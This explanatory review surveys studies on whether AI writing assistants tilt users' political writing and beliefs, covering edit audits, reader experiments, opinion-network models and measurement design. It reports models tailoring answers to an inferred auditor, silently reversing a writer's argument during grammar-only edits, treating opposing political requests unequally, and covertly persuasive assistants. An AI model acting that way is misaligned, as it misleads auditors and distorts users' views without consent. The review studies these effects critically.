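A model's stated opinions are easier to measure than its edits, but they only partly predict the direction of those edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement about every topic and compared its stance with the direction of the edits. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in the edits (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

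The models wrote favourable statements about atheism but tended to move users' posts against it. A company that checked only its model's stated opinions would have expected it to move posts in favour of atheism.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political tests, and all of them leaned left by default. They moved right when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, but moved left only an eighth as far when it presented the asker as a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models' default answers are already tailored to a progressive asker, in which case the default score partly reflects the model's inference about who is testing it.

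The instructions that a company adds to its product can matter as much as the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed this with "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok adds context to a post. The feature serves readers, so it isn't a writing assistant, but it is unusually easy to study because X has published its instructions. They ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones, by 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). When they removed one of the four guidelines, which included the words "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the gap shrank by 20 points and was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, so the feature may behave differently on other subjects.

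### Losing a position, or having it rewritten

An assistant can also weaken a user's position without favouring the other side. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

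According to the paper, heavy use "led to" this increase, but participants chose how much to use the model. Only 27 of the 55 used it heavily, and 12 refused to have it generate any of their essay. People without a strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to hand over the task, and might have written a neutral essay without the model.

The intent-to-treat comparison is between all 55 and the 45. The essays of the 28 light users resembled those of the people who wrote alone. If the light users were just as likely to stay neutral as people who wrote alone, the increase across the whole group would be:

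(27 / 55) × 68.9% ≈ 34%

That would still be a large effect if it were real, but 100 people are too few to estimate it well.

The team's study of editing avoids this problem because the researchers chose each model's task. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with comments from an expert and the students' own revisions. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts. The students made small changes that varied from essay to essay, while the models made larger changes that tended to go in a common direction, which the researchers describe as support for self-driving cars.

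The models sometimes changed the argument even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", an edit that a hurried writer could easily miss. The new wording reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion.

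Abdulhai and colleagues don't report how many essays changed sides, so we can't easily tell how common such errors are. They measured most of the movement with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but a more formal style can also change these numbers. The models also received the expert's comments on claims and evidence, which may have led them to do more than correct the grammar. The comments can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without them.

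Some models rewrite users' text much less than others. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) tested several small models on polishing messages. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words), while Llama-3.1-8B changed 36%. Qwen3-14B also preserved more of the social signals that the researchers tried to recover from the messages. Two assistants with the same "improve" button could therefore have quite different effects.

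### Comparing requests from opposite sides

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, test for bias without first defining neutral text. They send a model the same request about two subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and compare the answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a more limited critique. Someone who saw only one of the answers might find it reasonable. Phan and colleagues call this unequal treatment *covert political bias*.

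Each model gets two scores. *Sentiment consistency* is higher when the framing of the two answers is more alike, for instance when neither has more caveats or moralizing than the other. *Helpfulness consistency* is higher when the answers engage directly with the request. A model needs to do well on both, because it could get a good sentiment score by hedging every answer, and a good helpfulness score by writing propaganda for anyone who asks. Helpfulness consistency is an average of how helpful the answers are, so despite its name it doesn't measure whether the two sides get equal help.

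Seven frontier models scored between 25% and 47% on sentiment consistency and between 64% and 88% on helpfulness consistency. These scores don't show which side a model favours. They are also based on the assumption that the paired subjects deserve the same treatment, which is debatable for a pair such as Obama and Reagan, whose records differ.

The researchers then tried to train the bias out of Qwen3-14B using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model's answers are scored and it gradually learns to produce answers that score higher. On some prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers for helpfulness. On others, it compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic and gave the highest score to framing midway between them. It then multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer scored low even if it was balanced.

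Training on about 500 prompts of each kind raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness consistency from 52% to 95%, both higher than any of the frontier models' scores. The comparison somewhat favors Qwen3-14B because the researchers trained it on much the same qualities that they tested. But they used a different judge for the test, GPT-5.5, and the trained model also improved on other tests of political bias. This suggests that companies can reduce unequal treatment once they measure it. The main test doesn't show whether this kind of training also prevents tilted edits, because it used requests to take a position rather than drafts to revise.

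### From a tilted text to a changed opinion

All these results depend on automatic scoring, and errors in scoring don't always cancel out. The classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues used were right about 87% of the time on posts and 90% on arguments. Suppose that a classifier labels texts simply as for or against and gets 13% wrong in each direction. If 60% of the texts are in favour, the true tilt is 0.20, but the classifier will find:

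in favour: 0.60 × 0.87 + 0.40 × 0.13 = 57.4%

tilt: 0.574 − 0.426 ≈ 0.15

If the classifier mislabels supportive and opposing texts at the same rate, the tilt looks smaller than it is. But if it labels 13% of opposing texts as supportive and never makes the opposite mistake, the measured tilt will be 0.13 in a balanced set. Collecting more texts won't fix that. Researchers have to compare the classifier's labels with human labels, separately for supportive and opposing texts and for human-written and AI-edited texts.

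Language models can miss changes in meaning when asked to check an edit. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one such change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "some streams" into "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning was still the same. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the rest of the passage had also been reworded, as happens in ordinary polishing. A short checklist of things to look for removed most of these extra errors. The study is small, and one person chose the changes, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a model's general impression that an edit is faithful.

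The audits also cover only some of the assistants people use. IssueBench tested models from 2024, and eight of the nine models in the editing audit were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and such models are often smaller than the ones in commercial products. Most of the audits sent requests straight to the model, without the instructions that a company adds to its product. Those instructions can make a large difference, as the result for X shows.

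The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these audits measured whether users changed their minds. The experiments that found opinion shifts used inline suggestions, which the audits of drafting and editing didn't test. A rough comparison is still possible. For the suggestions in the social media experiment, the judges' labels imply a tilt of about 0.80 for full sentences and 0.43 for completions of sentences that participants had begun, if everything neither supportive nor balanced is counted as opposed.

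The tilt of about 0.5 against the death penalty in IssueBench lies between those two figures and is in the same direction as the assistant's tilt in the death-penalty study. Some ordinary models from 2024 therefore leaned about as strongly on that issue as a deliberately biased assistant. But on the impact of social media, GPT-4o-mini was neutral more consistently than on almost any other issue. If opinion shifts depend on the tilt of the suggestions, ordinary assistants could noticeably affect users' opinions on some issues and have almost no effect on others. Testing this would take an experiment in which people write with an unmodified assistant on issues where an audit has already measured its tilt.

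## What happens when other people read the assisted text?

People usually write for others, so an assistant can also affect readers who have never used one. Readers may misjudge what the writer thinks, or change their minds. If they then use the same assistant for their own posts, a small slant could spread well beyond the first audience.

Röttger and colleagues studied readers' impressions and opinions in five preregistered studies between June 2025 and June 2026, with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers, all in the UK. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how a slant might spread.

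### How the writers came across

In the main study, 1,501 people each wrote about three political propositions drawn at random from a list of 100. After writing each paragraph, they saw a model's version, which they edited in only 23% of cases and preferred to their own in 63%. Convenience can't explain that preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

A separate group of 10,017 readers each rated ten paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with any of them. The table shows how much AI assistance changed some of their ratings, on scales from 0 to 100.

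| What readers judged | Change with assistance |
|---|---|
| How extreme the writer's opinion is | +4.5 |
| How confident the writer is | +7.8 |
| How open the writer is to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| How clear the paragraph is | +9.5 |
| How informative the paragraph is | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer is | +9.6 |
| How angry the writer is | −3.7 |

Readers also judged the backgrounds of assisted writers differently. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high with assistance, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high.

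The change in extremity is real but modest, and much smaller than the gain in how informative the paragraphs seemed. Averaged over all 20 of the 0-to-100 scales, readers' ratings changed by similar amounts with Claude (8.8 points), DeepSeek (8.7) and ChatGPT (8.6). The writer's input made more difference than the choice of model. The average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number, 10.2 when given bullet points, 6.0 when asked to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" one.

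Assistance also made the writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, since a paragraph with an unusually low rating is likely to have happened to get harsh readers. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5, which chance differences between readers wouldn't cause.

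Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that assistance had made the impressions less accurate. So a writer may prefer the model's paragraph and sincerely feel that it captures their opinion better, even though it gives strangers a worse idea of what that opinion is.

Readers' ratings can't show whether the writers' own opinions shifted, which is what the co-writing experiments measure. A writer could approve a paragraph that overstates their view without changing what they believe.

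### Attempts to reduce the distortion

Perhaps the writers didn't know how the model changed the way they came across to readers. The second study tested this with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the model's paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the notice mentioned effects that writers tend to welcome (clearer, more relevant), effects they tend to dislike (more extreme, less open to other views), or both.

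No version of the warning reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. Each group had only about 160 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Still, the result is consistent with the death-penalty study, where warnings also failed, though those were about the assistant's bias rather than the writer's image.

The third study tried to change the model's output instead. Its 769 writers supplied bullet points because the main study had found the largest increase in extremity with that kind of input. Without any intervention, assistance made them seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers first added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's stance. With the instruction, the increase was 6.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

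They had more success with *reranking*, in which the model writes several candidate paragraphs and a second program picks one. The team trained two programs on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts the stance that readers will see in a candidate paragraph. The other predicts, from the bullet points alone, the stance that readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. For each candidate, the software calculates how much further from the neutral midpoint of 50 it would seem:

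gap = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

The software then multiplies the absolute gap by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme or by 0.448 if it is too moderate, and picks the candidate with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of error. If the writer's own paragraph would come across as 70, a candidate at 76 scores 6 × 0.688 = 4.1 and one at 62 scores 8 × 0.448 = 3.6, so the software picks the second, although it is further from 70.

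Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6% before rounding. But writers then preferred the assisted paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find the writer confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clear (0.52), so choosing less extreme paragraphs also removed about 27% of the gain in each of those traits. Most users say they don't want to come across as more extreme, but a company that used reranking to reduce this effect would have to offer them text they like less.

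The formula also doesn't account for which side of the midpoint a paragraph is on. It compares only distances from the midpoint, so a candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match for a writer at 70. This may be rare when the model is given the writer's reasons, but models do sometimes reverse an argument while editing, so a product would need a separate check for it.

### Do readers trust and believe assisted text more?

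In the fourth study, 802 readers played a game with real money. In each of four rounds they had 20 pence and could send any part of it to the author of a paragraph. They understood that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, but the researchers actually paid everyone a fixed return. Readers sent 1.56 pence more, on average, to authors who had used AI.

In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than unassisted paragraphs did.

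Both studies used the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which assistance had changed readers' ratings the most and the 200 in which it had changed them the least.

| Advantage of assisted over unassisted text | All pairs | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to the author | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Movement towards the paragraph's position | 1.41 points | Not significant | 2.87 points |

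Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortive assistance specifically, not from assistance in general. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because they selected pairs by how much the ratings had changed across 20 scales instead of assigning distortion at random. Extremity was only one part of that change, which also included clarity and informativeness. The main study had found that assistance changes ratings most when the person's own writing is weak. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably contain many poor paragraphs that a model turned into good ones, and readers would trust and believe the good ones more even if the writer's stance came through unchanged.

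Showing new readers both the reranked and the ordinary paragraphs from the third study would be a fairly direct test of whether less extreme text also persuades less. Both start from the same kind of input and differ in how extreme they make the writer seem, though they also differ a little in clarity.

The 1.41-point advantage applies to whatever position a paragraph takes, so we also can't use it to predict which way public opinion would move. If supporters and opponents of a policy use assistants and benefit from them equally, the two effects roughly cancel out in the average. Public opinion would move if one side used assistants more, or if the assistant tilted everyone's text the same way.

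### More extreme, or more neutral?

These results seem to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more essays that took no side. Both may well be right, because the two teams gave their models very different tasks.

In the studies by Röttger and colleagues, every request stated the writer's position. Participants in the other experiment answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?", and anyone who simply passed that question on to GPT-4o-mini did so without stating a position. GPT-4o-mini often writes a balanced text when a request names an issue neutrally, and usually argues for one side when the request favors a side.

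The questions and the measurements also differ. "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens" can be answered yes or no, while a sensible answer about money and happiness is "up to a point". Human readers placed each paragraph on a scale, which can show small shifts. GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, so a shift showed up only if it changed an essay's category. Self-selection among the heavy users may also have contributed to the difference in results.

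If the main reason is that the request leaves out the writer's position, the same assistant should make people look more extreme when they tell it their view and more neutral when they don't. Researchers could test this by randomly deciding which requests include the writer's position. Readers would overestimate how much the public disagrees in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

### A network of people who read each other's edited posts

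To see what a consistent tilt might do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and time passes in rounds. In each round, everyone reads their neighbours' posts and forms a new opinion:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' posts

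The number λ (lambda) is a person's stubbornness. At 0.3, people give 30% of the weight to the view they started with and 70% to what they read. The new ingredient is that an assistant edits each post, so that an opinion x reaches readers as f(x). In the simplest version, the edit is linear:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (nu) is the position that the assistant leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's position the assistant keeps. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.5 becomes 0.52, and a post at 0.7 stays at 0.7. The researchers compare such an assistant to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and always holds the opinion ν.

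Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5. Editing everyone's posts once would move the average post by:

(1 − m) × (ν − 0.5) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

This is the *one-off bias*. Working out where people's opinions end up takes three assumptions. Everyone uses the assistant for every post, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence balances out, meaning that each person has as much influence on others in total as others have on them. Friendships in which both people influence each other equally meet the last condition. The average post that people read is then just the population's average opinion after editing, so it is enough to follow that one number. After the first round it is:

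0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514

The increase of 0.014 is smaller than the one-off bias, because people are stubborn. But they now write their next posts from 0.514, and the assistant edits those as well. The second round adds another 0.0088 and the third 0.0056. Each round adds m(1 − λ) = 0.63 times as much as the one before, so the total is:

0.014 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.038

Dividing the total by the one-off bias gives the *amplification factor*, which for any values of λ and m is:

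(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 1.89

So a bias of 2 points on a 100-point scale becomes a shift of nearly 4 points, and about 90% of that shift happens within five rounds. How long a round lasts in real life is unknown.

The factor isn't always above 1. It exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, and stubbornness makes a big difference, as the same example shows with other values of λ:

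| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.008 |

People who give at least half the weight to their starting views therefore dampen the bias rather than amplify it. Having only some people use the assistant reduces the shift less than one might expect. If a random 60% of people used it, the same calculation with λ = 0.3 would give a final shift of about 0.025, roughly two-thirds of the shift with everyone using it.

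However, the linear edit pulls every post towards ν. With these numbers, a supporter at 0.9 appears to be at 0.88 and an opponent at 0.1 appears to be at 0.16. Both look more moderate than they are, whereas readers in the UK studies found assisted writers more extreme. The formula is best read as an account of how a tilt accumulates, not as a description of what assistants do to text.

The network model also leaves out the effect that the co-writing experiments measured. In the model, the assistant changes what a person's neighbours read but doesn't directly change that person's own opinion. If writers' opinions also move towards the text they have approved, the total shift should be larger than the formula predicts.

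### Where the figure of 8.9 comes from

For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the linear edit with curves fitted to the edits in their audit. These curves can push supporters and opponents by different amounts. They used a real Twitter network with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections, and repeated the simulations on smaller and larger networks from Facebook and Google Plus. Some users had Gemma 3 12B edit all their posts, and the rest never used it. The researchers invented the starting opinions, which clustered around 0.75 or 0.25 depending on whether a user leaned for or against.

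In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users started out in favour, so the average opinion began at about 0.45. When the assistant didn't edit any posts, the average stayed on the "against" side. It rose as more users adopted the assistant, which tilts posts on abortion towards "in favour". In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average settled even though some individuals' opinions never did.

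The researchers then varied stubbornness and the share of users who started out in favour, with 60% of users adopting the assistant. The largest final shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when people were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the assistant favoured the slightly smaller side.

That maximum is easy to misread because it is a ratio, which can be large even when the one-off bias is tiny, and because it is the most extreme result from a range of invented populations. In the linear formula, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require people to give their starting view about a tenth of the weight or less. That limit doesn't apply to the fitted curves, but few people are likely to give their starting view on abortion so little weight.

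In a more flexible version of the simulation, people could become less stubborn when they read views far from their starting position, and could use the assistant less when they held strong opinions. The average opinion moved further in the assistant's direction when people with strong opinions used the assistant less, even though this meant less editing overall. It moved less when disagreement made people less stubborn, even though lower stubbornness had increased the shift in the main simulations. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of behaviour that the researchers had to assume.

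### An assistant that keeps opponents talking

The connections in these simulations never change, but real people leave conversations they don't enjoy. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested how an assistant affects those choices in an experiment with 711 people in the United States. In each of 80 sessions, participants discussed a political topic that divided them, in chat groups of three or four. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay in their group, switch to another or start a new one.

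Some sessions had no assistant. In others, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own view, with instructions to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". In a third set, it also used the other members' views to suggest messages meant to acknowledge their points and find common ground. The researchers call this *relational* assistance.

The study measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. With relational assistance, this correlation fell by 0.135 over the session, a significantly steeper decline than without an assistant. The one-sided assistant made no clear difference to the correlation, but it widened the distance between the groups' opinions. About 37% of messages in the relational sessions came from the model, and in both kinds of assisted session people edited only 4% of the suggestions they used.

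The relational assistant seems to have worked by keeping the conversation friendly as groups became more mixed. In a later experiment, Huq and colleagues showed people the same advice as a plain instruction, without suggested messages. People's messages became slightly more positive, but segregation didn't fall.

This is good evidence that the design of an assistant can bring people with different opinions together, at least among strangers for twelve minutes. It doesn't contradict the network model, because it measures how mixed the groups are rather than how far opinions shift. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the groups became more mixed because people moved between them, not because their views converged. Under the assumptions behind the amplification factor, who is connected to whom doesn't affect the average shift. A friendly assistant that favours one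 side could therefore reduce segregation and still move everybody's opinions in the same direction.

### Do people update their opinions like this?

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes two steps researchers should take before anyone bases policy on such models: *calibration*, which means estimating the model's settings from data, and *validation*, which means checking its predictions against what happens. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the edits and the networks from real data, but they chose the stubbornness values themselves and haven't compared the predicted shifts with opinions on any platform. They suggest a large study on a real platform as the next step.

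*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have validated the underlying model for small and medium-sized groups. Most models of opinion have less support than that. But a few people discussing a question together pay attention to each other in a way that someone scrolling past hundreds of posts does not.

Related models have predicted national opinion poorly. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four of them to earlier waves of the European Social Survey to predict later ones, on subjects such as immigration in the UK and trust in the United Nations in Slovenia. None consistently beat a forecast of no change. The fitting procedure mostly chose settings that stopped the simulated people from influencing each other. The same procedure worked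 well on artificial data that the models had generated, so the procedure wasn't the problem.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model wasn't among the four models tested, and Moor-Smith and Carpentras warn against extending their result to every model. This particular criticism would also fit it poorly, because under the assumptions used above, it predicts "no change" in the population's average opinion unless something outside the network, such as a tilted assistant, pushes on it. But opinion had moved a good deal on the survey questions used in the test. Under this model, all of that movement would have to come from outside forces, which the model doesn't explain.

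There is also some evidence from a real platform that changing what people see can have little effect on what they think. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a large field experiment that reduced how much some users saw from sources that shared their politics. If people gave 70% of the weight to what they read, that change should have moved their opinions noticeably. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment changed which sources people saw, while an assistant changes how friends and strangers word their posts, and readers may be less on their guard against that. Still, the result is a reason to treat a stubbornness of 0.3 as too low for most political opinions. At higher values, the network would shrink an assistant's tilt instead of amplifying it.

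## How could opinion shifts be measured in a whole population of users?

Mor Naaman has argued that biased autocomplete could decide an election, telling Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome.

That number is realistic for a close race. Each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 20,000 switchers can overturn a lead of almost 40,000. Only about 15,000 votes separated the candidates in Pennsylvania's 2024 Senate race. The presidential margins there were larger (about 44,000 in 2016, 81,000 in 2020 and 120,000 in 2024), and a different result in Pennsylvania alone would not have changed who became president in any of those years.

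It is much less clear that a writing assistant could move 20,000 people. About 7 million Pennsylvanians vote in a presidential election, so the claim requires that:

share of voters exposed × share of those who switch = 20,000 / 7,000,000 ≈ 0.29%

Voters are "exposed" if they write about the race, or the issues that decide it, with an assistant that favours one side. About 3% of exposed voters have to switch if 10% of all voters are exposed, and 29% have to if only 1% are.

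In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponded to 21 percentage points on a hypothetical ballot proposal. By the same conversion, the shift of 0.2 from co-writing about social media would correspond to about 12 points. Votes for a candidate are probably harder to move than opinions on an unfamiliar policy, but 3% seems possible and 29% does not. The claim therefore depends heavily on how many people are exposed.

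The number of people who must be exposed also depends on how strongly the assistant leans and how long the shift lasts. The shift of 0.2 came from an assistant instructed to take one side, and the researchers measured it within minutes. If half of it fades before election day, twice as many people have to be exposed for the same overall effect.

### How often do people write about politics with an assistant?

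Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, so at most about 30% can have produced a draft or an edit.

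The share of conversations that are political depends on what counts as politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would average one about elections or voting every 20 weeks and one about the broader set of topics every 12 days or so. Individual users differ from this average, and a few enthusiasts may account for most of these conversations.

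Political use of AI rises before elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. A study run far from an election would therefore understate exposure in October, just before a general election.

Claude is also only one product, and 4.3% of US adults had used it in the past week, according to the latest of three survey waves by Epoch AI. None of these figures cover autocomplete in email programs, phone keyboards and social networks, the kind of help that shifted opinions in the experiments. No company appears to publish how often people use autocomplete to write about politics.

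### Who can look at the usage data?

In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw only the categories and their sizes, and the software dropped any category with too few conversations or accounts. Their contracts allowed them to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

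An outside team could use such a system to estimate how many people ask for help with political writing, and perhaps which side the drafts take. The team couldn't connect the conversations to anyone's survey answers. Errors would be hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. The three groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with Claude's data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

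The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Such a request should cover an assistant built into a large social network, but may not cover one built into a word processor. The Act doesn't oblige companies to run experiments designed by outsiders.

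Researchers could also ask members of an opinion panel, who answer the same questions every few months, to donate their chat histories or install software that records the suggestions they see. This would show who sees suggestions on which issues, which way those suggestions lean, and whether people's opinions later move in the same direction.

A correlation between the suggestions people receive and later changes in their opinions would not show that the suggestions caused the changes, because suggestions also depend on what people type. Someone who is becoming more conservative for other reasons will get more conservative suggestions and give more conservative answers in the next survey. People who agree to share their data may also be unusual. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 6,043 people completed a first survey, but only 784 of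 them ran a browser extension that recorded their feeds, although the researchers offered extra money for it.

### Why changed text doesn't show changed belief

Published text is much easier to collect than private logs, and researchers have already used it to track the spread of AI writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; final version published in Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026). They used a detection program to estimate how many of about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts a model had written. They also measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text each month.

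This variation declined in all three collections after the launch of ChatGPT, though in the abstracts it was already declining. In the Reddit stories and the abstracts, the share of AI-written text helped predict later variation, as one would expect if AI were making people's writing more alike. The Reddit result is fragile because the analysis used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

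Sourati and colleagues then had three models polish human texts. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%, while 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. A text can score that high even if the polishing changed the writer's position. The edit by Claude Haiku that reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars changed only a few words, and an edit that small can easily have little effect on a similarity score.

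Neither the style nor the stance of people's posts measures what they believe. Suppose that people write 30% of the posts about a policy with an assistant, and that the assistant changes 10 in every 100 of those posts from opposition to support. The share of supportive posts would rise by three percentage points even if nobody had changed their mind. The same rise could occur because an assistant makes posting easier for people who already support the policy, or because of something in the news. A search for AI-written posts would also miss any influence on people who read suggestions without accepting them.

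Text written with AI assistance may make its writers' opinions harder to infer. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that after models rewrote people's texts, computer programs were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying the writers' personal characteristics. Sourati and colleagues set out to study political leaning among other traits.

Speech is a little more informative, because people don't see suggestions while they talk. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that found words ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", becoming more common across 740,249 hours of recorded content. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. But if people pick up words from a model and use them later, they might pick up arguments too. Researchers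 could test this by asking people to write or talk about an issue without help some weeks after using an assistant. That would measure what people express without a model, but researchers would still need a survey question to measure what they believe.

### How exposure dilutes the effect

Finding out whether an assistant changes opinions across a population takes a randomized experiment, or something close to one. The main difficulty is that most users will never write about the issue in question. If using a biased assistant shifts opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and 10% of users are exposed, the average shift across all users is:

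0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02

The sample-size formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect then gives:

15.7 / 0.02² ≈ 39,000 people per group

Exposing a tenth as many people multiplies the required sample by 100.

| Share of users exposed | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 390 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 3.9 million |

Even with good baseline measurements, detecting a small shift in opinion can take a very large sample. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 respondents in their final survey and six earlier measures of each person's opinion on basic income. Their standard error was 0.018, so they had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.05 (2.8 × 0.018). To detect a shift of 0.02 with the same probability, they would have needed more than six times as many respondents, or about 16,000. They had sent invitations to 4.97 million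 registered voters, and at the same response rate they would have needed to send more than 30 million.

A better solution is to identify the users who are likely to be exposed before assigning anyone to a group. If researchers could identify the 10% of users who will write about the issue, they would need only 390 of them per group, and would have to screen about 7,800 users to fill both groups. Researchers could use past behaviour to predict exposure. Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions switched on, to see how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift more, which suggests that passing mentions had little effect however often they occurred.

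The software could also record when someone in either group starts to write about the issue, and researchers could survey only those people. This comparison is fair if the version of the assistant people are given doesn't affect whether they start writing about the issue.

The timing of the survey matters too. The covert chatbot's average effect was 0.034 standard deviations, but it was 0.059 among people whose conversations had given it an opening to bring up basic income in the week before the final survey, and 0.099 among those with an opening in the last 24 hours. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as causal, because they depend on what people did during the experiment. But if shifts fade within days, a single survey at the end of two months will miss most of them.

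### Random changes inside the product

The company that runs an assistant can deal with dilution most easily, because it has millions of users and can change what they see. It could randomly give some users the current assistant and others a version with more balanced suggestions, then give a short survey to a sample of each group. The difference between their answers would be the intent-to-treat effect of the existing lean on real users writing about whatever they choose. Reducing a lean is also easier to defend than adding one for an experiment.

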